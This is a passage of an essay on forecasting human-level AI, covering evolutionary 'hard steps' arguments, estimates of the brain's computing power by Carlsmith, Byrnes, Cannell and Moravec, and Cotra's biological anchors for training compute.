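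Each candidate seems to have happened only once, which suggests that it was improbable. Mills and colleagues answer that later attempts may have lost out to the first success or died out without leaving a trace. The ancestors of plants absorbed bacteria more than a billion years ago, and these became the structures that carry out photosynthesis. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago, although biologists had long believed that this happened only once. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had died out a billion years ago, we would not know that they had existed.

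Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved Carter's model, and Hanson still prefers it. In *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025), he grants that any one of the steps might have been delayed until conditions were right. But if none of the steps were hard, he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence that they are spaced so evenly and that the gaps between them are about as long as the time Earth has left. He also asks why, in that case, we see no sign of anyone else in the universe.

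His point about the silent sky is better. The gaps between hard steps should be equal only on average. In a single history, they should be about as uneven as the gaps between dates picked at random. The gaps between the five usual candidates differ by no more than a factor of two or three, which is more regular than we would expect from the model. People also chose these candidates after the fact, from a long list of events in Earth's history.

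### If the last step was pure luck

On the most pessimistic reading that fits this evidence, people evolved from apes through a single enormous piece of luck. An online essay, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, argues that designing a general intelligence may be an intractable problem, in which the search grows exponentially with program length. It divides human intelligence into an easy part, which natural selection could improve gradually, and a hard part, which appeared by a fluke in a chimp-like ancestor. Selection then quickly adapted the easy part to use the hard part.

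If that were right, engineers could not find the hard part by searching for it and would have to copy it from the brain. This reverses the conclusion usually drawn about AI from the selection effect. The luckier evolution was, the stronger the case for copying its result, because working designs would be as rare as Hassabis and colleagues supposed.

The essay's case for intractability rests mostly on loose resemblances to known hard problems. Its writer accepted a reader's objection that a problem can be exponentially hard in general but manageable at the size that matters, here human-level intelligence. AI's progress is a more serious objection, because trained networks now do original mathematics, which should require the hard part of intelligence if anything does. One could reply that the networks got the hard part from human writing, but then engineers can benefit from evolution's luck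 without reverse-engineering a brain.

### What this means for engineers

Luck early in evolution matters much less for AI than recent luck would. If the origin of life or of complex cells was a freak event, that doesn't make AI harder to build, because engineers already have computers. Early neurons are more troubling, because they might have some property that engineers have missed. Octopuses and crows evolved intelligence separately from apes, which suggests that most of the steps from early neurons to apes did not require rare luck. The timing of evolution leaves room for about one hard step after apes.

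Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution without destroying it. The argument is very strong under the Self-Indication Assumption and has perhaps moderate support under the Self-Sampling Assumption. Neither assumption supports the separate claim that engineers can do what evolution did, which in 2012 rested largely on optimism. Progress in AI has since supplied much of the missing evidence. Machines already have abilities in mathematics and programming, so the argument from evolution is nearly unnecessary there.

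The argument is now most useful for abilities that machines still lack, such as handling unfamiliar objects and learning continually from a few experiences. Crows and octopuses do both, and they evolved much of this ability independently of us, so a selection effect is unlikely to be making it seem far easier to evolve than it was. This is a good reason to think such abilities are within reach, but not to expect them by any particular date. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce them, and we can't infer from the argument how much faster engineers will be.

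## How much computation human-level thinking needs

Crows and octopuses make it more likely that engineers can build a mind, but they don't show how powerful a computer it would need. Carlsmith investigated this in 2020. He is a philosopher by training, so he consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He tried four methods: counting the signals between neurons, comparing parts of the brain with programs that do similar work, calculating how much computation physics allows with the energy the brain uses, and, briefly, looking at how fast the brain moves information. His estimates cover the compute needed to run such a system, not the larger amount needed to train it.

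### Counting the brain's signals

Whatever happens inside a neuron can affect thought only by changing the signals it sends to other cells. A program that reproduces those signals accurately can therefore leave out most of the chemistry behind them, which makes it possible to count the computations that human-level thinking needs.

The most common signal is a spike arriving at a synapse. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. In the simplest model, each event adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving cell. That takes one addition, or 1 FLOP. Real synapses are more complicated. The effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 thousandths of a second, for example, and one engineer allowed 40 FLOP to reproduce this. Carlsmith sets his upper figure at 100 FLOP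 to leave some room:

Low estimate: 10¹³ events × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

High estimate: 10¹⁵ events × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A program also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, so you might expect this to add very little. But a synapse needs attention only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, while a program may have to update each neuron's voltage a thousand times a second. The cost then depends on how much detail the model of a neuron includes. Carlsmith gives these estimates for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons:

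| Model of one neuron | FLOP per thousandth of a second | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network, updated 100 times a second | 0.1 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the membrane | 1,200 | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network trained to imitate a detailed simulation of a cortical neuron | 10 million | 10²¹ |

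Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model already has more detail than necessary, so he keeps 10¹⁷ FLOP/s as the top of his range. The main challenge to that view is the deep network that David Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2020 to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a simulated cortical neuron would fire. It was very accurate, and if every neuron needed that much arithmetic, the brain would need 10²¹ FLOP/s. But nobody has shown that a model using less computation couldn't do the same job, and a far simpler model predicted the voltage of a different simulated cortical neuron with more than 90 percent accuracy. The deep network was also imitating a simulation that received random inputs, not a living cell.

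Some of the experts argued that neurons must do simple work because they take in and send out so few bits. Carlsmith likes this argument and hopes somebody will make it precise, but he points out that it can't be right in general. One 240-digit number takes only about 800 bits to write down, yet finding its two prime factors took roughly 900 years of processor time.

A machine that matches a person also has to keep learning while it runs. Carlsmith guesses that the computation for learning fits within the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow and need fewer updates, but he calls it a significant source of uncertainty. He expects the brain's other signals to add little. Glial cells, for instance, support neurons and exchange signals with them, and are about as numerous, but each uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron.

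Neuroscientists may also be wrong about which signals matter. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple processor used in early home computers. Although they could observe and alter anything in it, the methods produced interesting patterns but no useful account of how the chip processes information.

### From the eye to the whole brain

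Another way to get an estimate is to find a piece of the brain whose job a program can already do. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It reports edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. The robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take

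100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which brings the total to 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec meant this as the computation needed by efficient programs that do the work of whole groups of neurons. It allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one.

The estimate depends heavily on how the retina figure is scaled up to the whole brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he scaled the same figure by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations a second. Carlsmith considers scaling by volume, mass, neurons, synapses and energy use, and finds factors from a thousand to a million. Moravec's retina figure could therefore imply anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain.

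The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. It adapts to changes in light, anticipates motion and can signal that something expected is missing. The neural networks that best predict its output for natural images use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling them up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his range is too low. It is weak because nobody has shown that the retina's job needs such large networks, and because the retina is more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience.

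Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's own summary of the study, includes a similar calculation for the visual cortex. A program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and at that speed the program would use 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To get a high estimate, Carlsmith supposes that matching human vision would take 1,000 times as much, and that the brain does this work with only 1 percent of its primary visual cortex, or at most 0.03 percent of all its neurons. Scaling up to the whole brain gives between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls these inputs "very made-up". But even these generous assumptions give a result only slightly above 10¹⁷, so the top of his overall range is probably not far too low.

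### What 20 watts can pay for

Physics offers a possible ceiling. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain's 20 watts can therefore pay for at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. If each operation erased eight bits, an ideal computer running on the brain's power could perform at most about 10²¹ FLOP/s. With today's multiplier circuits, which erase many more bits, the limit would be about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

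This doesn't prove that 10²¹ is enough, because the brain may not work by anything like computer arithmetic. In theory a machine can do very long calculations while erasing hardly any bits, so imitating the brain might take many FLOP for every bit the brain erases. Even so, several of Carlsmith's experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower. One reason, given by Byrnes, is that a spike travelling along an axon uses energy the whole way but only moves a bit from one place to another. According to Carlsmith, a typical spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times Landauer's minimum, and Byrnes doubts that it does anything like a corresponding amount of computing.

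The fourth method, based on communication, is the least developed. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, made a loose comparison in which the brain moves information no better than a V100 chip. That would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts took the ratio of communication to arithmetic in eight supercomputers, applied it to the brain, and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

### Enough, and perhaps far more than enough

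Carlsmith gives less than a 10 percent chance that human-level performance needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. His central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a million times lower, so the amount needed is still very uncertain.

These are estimates of how much computation would be enough for human-level thinking, and the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith also avoids naming a number of FLOP/s that is "equivalent" to the brain. It makes sense to ask how many bricks would be enough to build a replacement for a steel bridge, but not how many bricks the steel bridge is equal to. He doesn't claim that a machine with the right abilities would be conscious.

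Besides evolution's limits as a designer, two things suggest that the brain uses more computation than human-level thinking needs. Groups of neurons may carry much the same signal, in which case a program wouldn't need to model each one. Much of the brain also deals with smell, digestion and other functions that aren't needed for abstract thinking such as mathematics.

Christiano, by contrast, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. The most likely examples are seeing and moving, the ancient skills that Moravec stressed. If he is right, a machine that had to do everything a person can would need nearly as much computation as the brain. The amount the brain uses could still be far more than a machine would need for algebra, even if it is close to the minimum for catching a ball.

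### One gaming computer

Byrnes thinks the figure for the brain is higher than a human-level mind needs. In January 2023 he gave a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming computer, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough to run such a mind at human speed. He gave an 85 percent chance that a gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. By "human-level" he means as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also assumes that researchers have known how to build such a mind for about three years and have had time to make it efficient.

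Steven Byrnes's calculation in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* starts from Carlsmith's count and takes the low end at each step. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, because he traces the higher number partly to an unexplained figure in a talk. He thinks 0.1 spikes a second is a better guess than 1, and that one FLOP is plenty for each spike at a synapse. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, before he divides by 100 to account for the waste in imitating neurons, so he considers 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper limit. An RTX 4090 graphics card can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, slightly below that limit.

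The median of 108 forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, thousands of times higher than Byrnes's estimate. Byrnes suspects that these forecasters were imagining scaled-up versions of today's methods, whereas he expects a new algorithm. He cares about the answer because a mind that could run on a gaming computer would be nearly impossible to regulate, and people had apparently already bought 130,000 of these graphics cards.

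A computer must also store everything the mind knows. Moravec allowed one byte for each synapse, or 100 terabytes for the brain. Byrnes estimated only 10 gigabytes, which is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and guessed that its contents would compress to about 100 gigabytes. He also guessed that it contains 100 times as much knowledge about grammar, celebrities, insects and so on as any one person has, so one person's knowledge of this kind would take up 1 gigabyte. If a tenth of the cortex stores such knowledge, the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he calculated that this equals permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seemed rather high to him.

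To explain why the brain would use so many synapses for so little information, Byrnes points out that it can't share weights as a convolutional network does, so each patch of visual cortex has to learn its own edge detectors. More generally, a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses.

One reader objected that Byrnes had assumed his conclusion, because comparing people with GPT-3 works only if GPT-3 already held everything that human-level use of language requires. Another reader brought up Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text alone would take about 3 gigabytes compressed, and in June 2024 he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. He also conceded that he had confused how much useful information a brain has stored with how much it can store. A learner may need a lot of spare room to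 keep track of ideas that will mostly turn out to be wrong.

Byrnes says that the correction hardly changed his odds, but it matters for the machine he named. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a mind of 100 gigabytes would need five of them, or would have to keep most of its knowledge in slower memory elsewhere in the computer. The card can read 10¹² bytes a second, enough to go through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second but 100 gigabytes only ten times. Byrnes thinks this would be enough, because most memories seem to stay inactive until something, such as a friend's reminder, triggers them.

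A critic commenting below the essay argued that the card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. The brain's activity is sparse, so a program that imitated it would spend most of its time waiting for data. The critic estimated that a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 100 such cards. Byrnes's answer is that a good program wouldn't imitate the synapses at all.

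He also listed ways he might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a vast amount of computation, and will use brute force instead. He ranks problems nobody has thought of next, along with the possibility that his memory argument is badly confused and a machine needs 10 to 100 terabytes.

### A chip from 1982

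Yudkowsky went much further in a conversation that Byrnes quotes, saying that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with poorer control of fine movements. He separately said he wouldn't be surprised if people, without a superintelligence's help, eventually got a general intelligence to run on a home computer from 1995, after something like a hundred or a thousand years of work.

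A 286 runs about two million instructions a second, and Byrnes's figure is 50 million times higher. Byrnes could find no written argument for the claim. In 2002 Yudkowsky listed raw computing power among the brain's probable advantages over machines. That is compatible with the later claim, which is about the best possible software, not software that people knew how to write.

One objection is that a 286 is too slow to process detailed images. Million-point pictures arriving ten times a second contain ten million points a second, and a 286 couldn't carry out even one instruction for each. This is a weak objection to a claim about intelligence, because blind people think as well as anyone else and a machine could use smaller pictures.

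The objection from memory is better. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, about the uncompressed text of 30 ordinary books. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for a mind with so little knowledge to do what people do. A very clever program might work some things out as needed instead of storing them, but a 286 is probably too slow for that. Home computers in 1995 typically had 8 or 16 megabytes of working memory, so they have much the same problem, although they could store more on a disk.

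Nobody can disprove Yudkowsky's claim about the least computation that intelligence requires, because mathematicians have no method for calculating that minimum. But nothing people have built comes close to what he claims is possible, so the claim needs an argument, and he has not given one.

### How close the brain is to physical limits

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is close to the best that physics allows for a machine of its size and power. Sending a bit along a wire takes a minimum amount of energy for every nanometre. Cannell uses the total length of the brain's wiring and a rate of about 10 bits a second to calculate that its signals need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Synapses need about as much again. A synapse must move about 100,000 charged particles to multiply two quantities to 8-bit accuracy, because with fewer, random noise would make the result less accurate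 than that. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts and concludes that it is within a factor of ten or so of the limit.

This would also explain why the brain is slow. Cannell estimates that a brain of the same design running a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts. If it ran a million times faster, it would use 10 megawatts and its surface would be far hotter than the sun's.

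Ordinary chips are badly suited to this kind of work because they keep memory and arithmetic apart. According to Cannell, a single graphics chip from 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a circuit the size of a brain, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Fetching 10¹⁵ bits from memory chips 3 centimetres away would use about 3,000 joules, and doing so 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. In a brain, the weights stay in the synapses and only the spikes travel. Cannell and Byrnes roughly agree about how much arithmetic the brain does, but disagree about whether a machine could work with a much smaller memory.

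Even if Cannell is right about the physics, that doesn't settle how much computation thinking requires. Energy efficiency is the number of operations a machine gets from each joule, while algorithmic efficiency is the number of operations it needs to finish a task. A naive program that alphabetizes a million names by comparing nearly every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good one makes about 20 million. If both run on the same chip and each comparison takes the same energy, the good program uses 1/25,000 as much energy.

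A brain could likewise use almost no energy on each synaptic event and still use far more events than a task requires. At 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, someone who takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers uses about 6 × 10¹⁵ of them. Most of these have nothing to do with the calculation, but a processor needs only one multiplication operation. Cannell concedes that the brain is probably inefficient at tasks like this, and says his article does not directly address how well the brain's learned software suits its tasks.

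Cannell argues that the brain's circuits are efficient, citing mainly how quickly people see. They can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for only about a dozen sequential steps. But the brain does an enormous number of things at once, so this is better evidence about speed than about the total amount of computation. Artificial networks also learn features like those in the first stage of the visual cortex, which suggests that the features are good ones. Vision is one of the oldest abilities to have evolved, though, and Cannell's evidence doesn't show that the brain is equally good at science.

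Cannell therefore predicts that if the brain is near the physical limits, human-level AI will arrive only when computer hardware is also close to its limits, and there will be little room for rapid improvement afterwards. This would follow if machines had to do as many operations as the brain does. But better software could leave a lot of room for improvement even if hardware stopped getting better.

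### Getting the same result with less

Chess shows how much software can reduce the computation needed for a task that once seemed to require a great mind. Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware* that computer chess supported his estimate for the brain. Christiano drew nearly the opposite lesson in 2018, remarking that a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain" can play chess much better than a person. As a rough check, Byrnes compared a superhuman chess network, which has fewer than 50 million parameters, with a honey bee, which has perhaps a billion synapses.

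That comparison is about size, though, and Christiano's point is about computation. A chess network uses each parameter many times for a single position and usually examines thousands of positions a second, so it may well perform more arithmetic operations a second than the bee's 10⁸ to 10⁹ synaptic events. Pocket Fritz 4, an older kind of program, is a better example. In 2009 it won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, running on a 528-megahertz mobile phone. The phone could carry out at most about half a billion instructions a second, which is within the bee's range. The program examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997. So the power of the early chess machines was a poor guide to how much computation chess requires.

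Science may use the brain much more fully than chess, which has a few simple rules and a board of 64 squares. Christiano thought it did, but he wasn't sure by how much. He found it conceivable that a mind no more powerful than a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, would beat people at both.

Language models of a given ability have also become much smaller. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, the smallest model to score above 60 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. That is a 142-fold reduction in about two years, or a halving about every three and a half months. In 2025, Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University found almost the same rate when they compared many openly available models on several tests.

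These measurements probably exaggerate the trend. Small models often learn from the answers of larger ones, and their training data may include test questions. A small model may also match a large one on a test and still do much worse on obscure subjects. Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so computation per answer has fallen less than model size. The trend also can't last long. Five more years at this rate would shrink a trillion-parameter model to about five million parameters, too few to store more than a small fraction of the same information. But the early models were clearly far above the minimum size for their abilities, which makes it easier to believe that the brain is too.

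### What today's models use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their best models, so outsiders don't know how many operations those models perform per second of work. Models that anyone can download give a rough idea. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Each parameter in use takes one multiplication and one addition, so at 50 tokens a second the model needs about

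2 × 32 billion × 50 = 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

Long texts add to this computation, because the model also has to compare each new token with the earlier ones. Even so, it is about 3 percent of Byrnes's figure for a human-level mind and 0.3 percent of Carlsmith's. A model that used ten times as many parameters for each token would still be below both. But at one byte per parameter, Kimi K2 takes up a terabyte of memory, ten times Byrnes's corrected limit for a person, so Cannell has a point that the difficulty lies in memory.

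A laboratory can also run many copies of a model on one hard problem for hours, which multiplies the total computation. But a single copy can write fluently and program well while doing less computation than the brain does, by most estimates. Nobody knows how much more a machine would need to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen or keep learning for years, because no program can yet do those things as well as a person.

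## What it costs to find a mind: evolution, a human lifetime and a training run

Somebody has to find a human-level mind before anyone can run one, and nobody knows how long a search that will take. Forecasters have looked for clues in two searches biology has already completed: the evolution of the human brain and the learning each person does while growing up.

### Rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power it would take to evolve intelligence again in a simulation. They expected most of the computing to go into testing the candidates, because nobody can tell how clever a simulated creature is without running its brain, so they counted neurons instead of animals. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. Our own ancestors add very little to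 the total, since fewer than ten million people were alive at any one time before farming.

The simulation would have to cover a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. To finish in one year it would have to run a billion times faster than life:

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × FLOP/s per neuron = 10³⁴ × FLOP/s per neuron

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to rerun evolution in a year |
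|---|---|---|
| Model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Detailed model of a neuron's many sections | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one should be 10³⁴. The correction strengthens their conclusion that faster computers alone won't be enough. The best supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were improving tenfold every 6.7 years. After a century at that pace, the supercomputer would reach almost exactly 10³¹ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the corrected minimum.

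Energy would be a problem too. A year at 10³⁴ FLOP/s comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations. Today's AI chips do roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so even the version that needs the least computation would use as much energy as humanity now uses in about 500 million years.

An engineer would have no reason to repeat all of evolution. Much of natural selection acted on things a programmer doesn't have to develop, such as the chemistry that powers a cell, or on contests between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also had no goal of producing intelligence, and the ability to learn is of little use to an animal that will probably die young. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep occurring. An engineer could avoid such waste and give candidate programs a series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests.

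Shulman and Bostrom could find no basis for estimating how much this would reduce the computing power needed, and wrote that it might be by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cutting the low estimate by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10²⁹ FLOP/s, far beyond any computer, while cutting it by 25 leaves 10⁹, which a phone can manage. So the estimate shows that copying evolution step by step is hopeless, but gives almost no indication of how much computing power a well-designed search would need.

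Natural selection succeeded because it could build on small improvements; it couldn't have tried every possible genome. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived, and a stretch of DNA only 67 letters long has more than 10⁴⁰ possible versions. Gradient descent also exploits small improvements, but much more efficiently.

### A direction for every weight

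When an animal dies without offspring, its death provides one piece of information for natural selection about all of its genes together. Gradient descent uses backpropagation to find a separate direction of change for every weight in a network, which takes surprisingly little computation. Running a network on one word takes about two operations per weight, and a training step takes about six, so a training step takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary run, however many weights there are.

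Suppose a network has 100 weights, each 1 away from its best value, and the error is the sum of the squares of these distances, so it starts at 100. With a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent shrinks every distance by a tenth at each step, and the error falls below 1 after 22 steps. Those steps take as much computation as 66 runs of the network.

A search by mutation and selection picks a weight at random, moves it up or down by 0.1, runs the network, and keeps the change if the error has fallen. Bringing the error down to 1 takes at least 900 successful changes. At most half of the attempts succeed, so the search needs at least 1,800 runs on average. With a million weights, gradient descent reaches the same accuracy per weight in the same 66 runs, while mutation needs at least 18 million. Mutating all the weights at once doesn't solve this, because about half of the changes do harm and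 nearly cancel the rest.

This example is unfair to evolution in some ways. Sexual reproduction can combine useful mutations that arose in different animals. Real networks also rarely get such a clear error signal. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained game-playing networks by making random changes to their weights, and matched a standard gradient method on most Atari games with only 3 to 10 times as much data. The rewards in those games are infrequent and noisy, so the gradient method could only roughly estimate the slope. Predicting text suits gradient descent much better, because the network's error can be calculated exactly for every word.

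Gradient descent also does only part of what evolution did, since people choose the design, whereas evolution produced both neurons and the rules by which they learn. The effort needed to find a mind therefore depends on how much of the design people can supply.

### One lifetime of thinking

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it might take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. To cover the whole range of possibilities, she used six biological anchors, quantities from biology that serve as starting points for a guess. All her estimates assume the algorithms of 2020.

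Her lowest anchor is the computation that a brain does while its owner grows up. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Cotra allows a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or a third of a human lifetime's computation. The research group Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. In mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Developers now rarely publish such details, but an online essay, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest models of 2026.

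| Training run | FLOP | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| Largest models of 2026 (a guess) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1,300 |

The last column is only as accurate as the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took five lifetimes of computation instead of 500.

Cotra never expected one lifetime's computation to be enough. GPT-3 had already been trained on far more text than any person could read, and was still much less useful than a person in most jobs. She also thought, from comparisons with other technologies, that manufactured things usually cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. She therefore put the median for this anchor at 10²⁷ FLOP. She then raised it to 10²⁸, because a run well below 10²⁷ was already affordable and she thought some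 company would have paid for it if it could transform the economy.

By that outside guess, the largest runs have now passed 10²⁷, but there has been no tenfold jump in economic growth.

A deeper problem is that the anchor's 10²⁴ operations leave out the evolution that produced the learning rules and drives a baby is born with. One lifetime of computation may be more than engineers need if they can write down equally good learning rules, as Byrnes expects, but far too little if they have to find the rules by search.

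### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Three of Cotra's other anchors assume a neural network of roughly the brain's size. Its training compute is the product of three quantities:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of running × horizon in seconds × number of examples

The horizon is how long the network has to act before anyone can tell how well it did. For predicting the next word, it is about a second. For running a research project it could be a year. Cotra supposes that the network runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, and has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. From the behaviour of existing networks, she estimates that *P* parameters need about 1,700 × *P*⁰·⁸ examples, which here comes to 6.5 × 10¹⁴. With a horizon of one year the product is

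10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁷) × (6.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP.

Cotra uses ranges instead of single values, and her medians are somewhat lower than such products. The percentages in the table are the probabilities she gives each anchor. The remaining 10 percent is her probability that even the largest anchor isn't enough.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's thinking up to age 32, with a large allowance for worse methods | 10²⁸ | 5% |
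| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the thinking of all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

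For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that the typical ancestor was a tiny worm. About 10²¹ of these worms live at any time, each doing perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s, and neurons have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying these numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom counted insects instead of worms, but the corrected low end of their range, 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, is close to Cotra's figure.

Cotra thinks engineers can search much better than evolution did. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game *StarCraft* at a professional level, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. By her estimate, the world's animals together performed more computation than that every second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

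The figure may still be too low for a true rerun of evolution. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the figure covers the animals' brains but leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world they lived in. Simulating an ocean in enough detail to evolve a fish might take far more computation than simulating the fish's brain. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that so much realism would be necessary, and expected simpler environments designed to reward reasoning to work better.

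The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched through short genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design a network with so few parameters. She calculated that if a model had to learn only a mouse-sized genome, training it to pick up new video games as fast as a person would have cost just two or three million dollars in 2020, but nobody had done it.

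The choice of horizon matters most, since going from half a minute to a year multiplies the compute needed by ten million. Cotra took long horizons seriously because evolution needed whole lifetimes to select the animals that were better at learning. But she also listed ways to avoid them: a model could imitate people who already know what pays off later, people could reward promising steps before the final results are known, or developers could train short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Developers have since done all of these, and the resulting models can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is good evidence for the shorter horizons, at least where people have written down what they know or a computer can check the answer.

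### Yudkowsky's objection

Cotra combined these estimates with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which he wrote as a series of imaginary conversations. The first is with Moravec in 1988. Moravec put the brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to match that by about 2010, and strong AI to arrive at around the same time. The hardware arrived in 2008, but strong AI didn't arrive with it.

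According to Yudkowsky, the date depends on three things: the growth of computing power, which people can plot on a graph; progress in understanding how thinking works, which is much harder to measure; and how much computing power it takes to build a mind at each level of understanding. He says we know almost nothing about the last. He illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing the current minimum.

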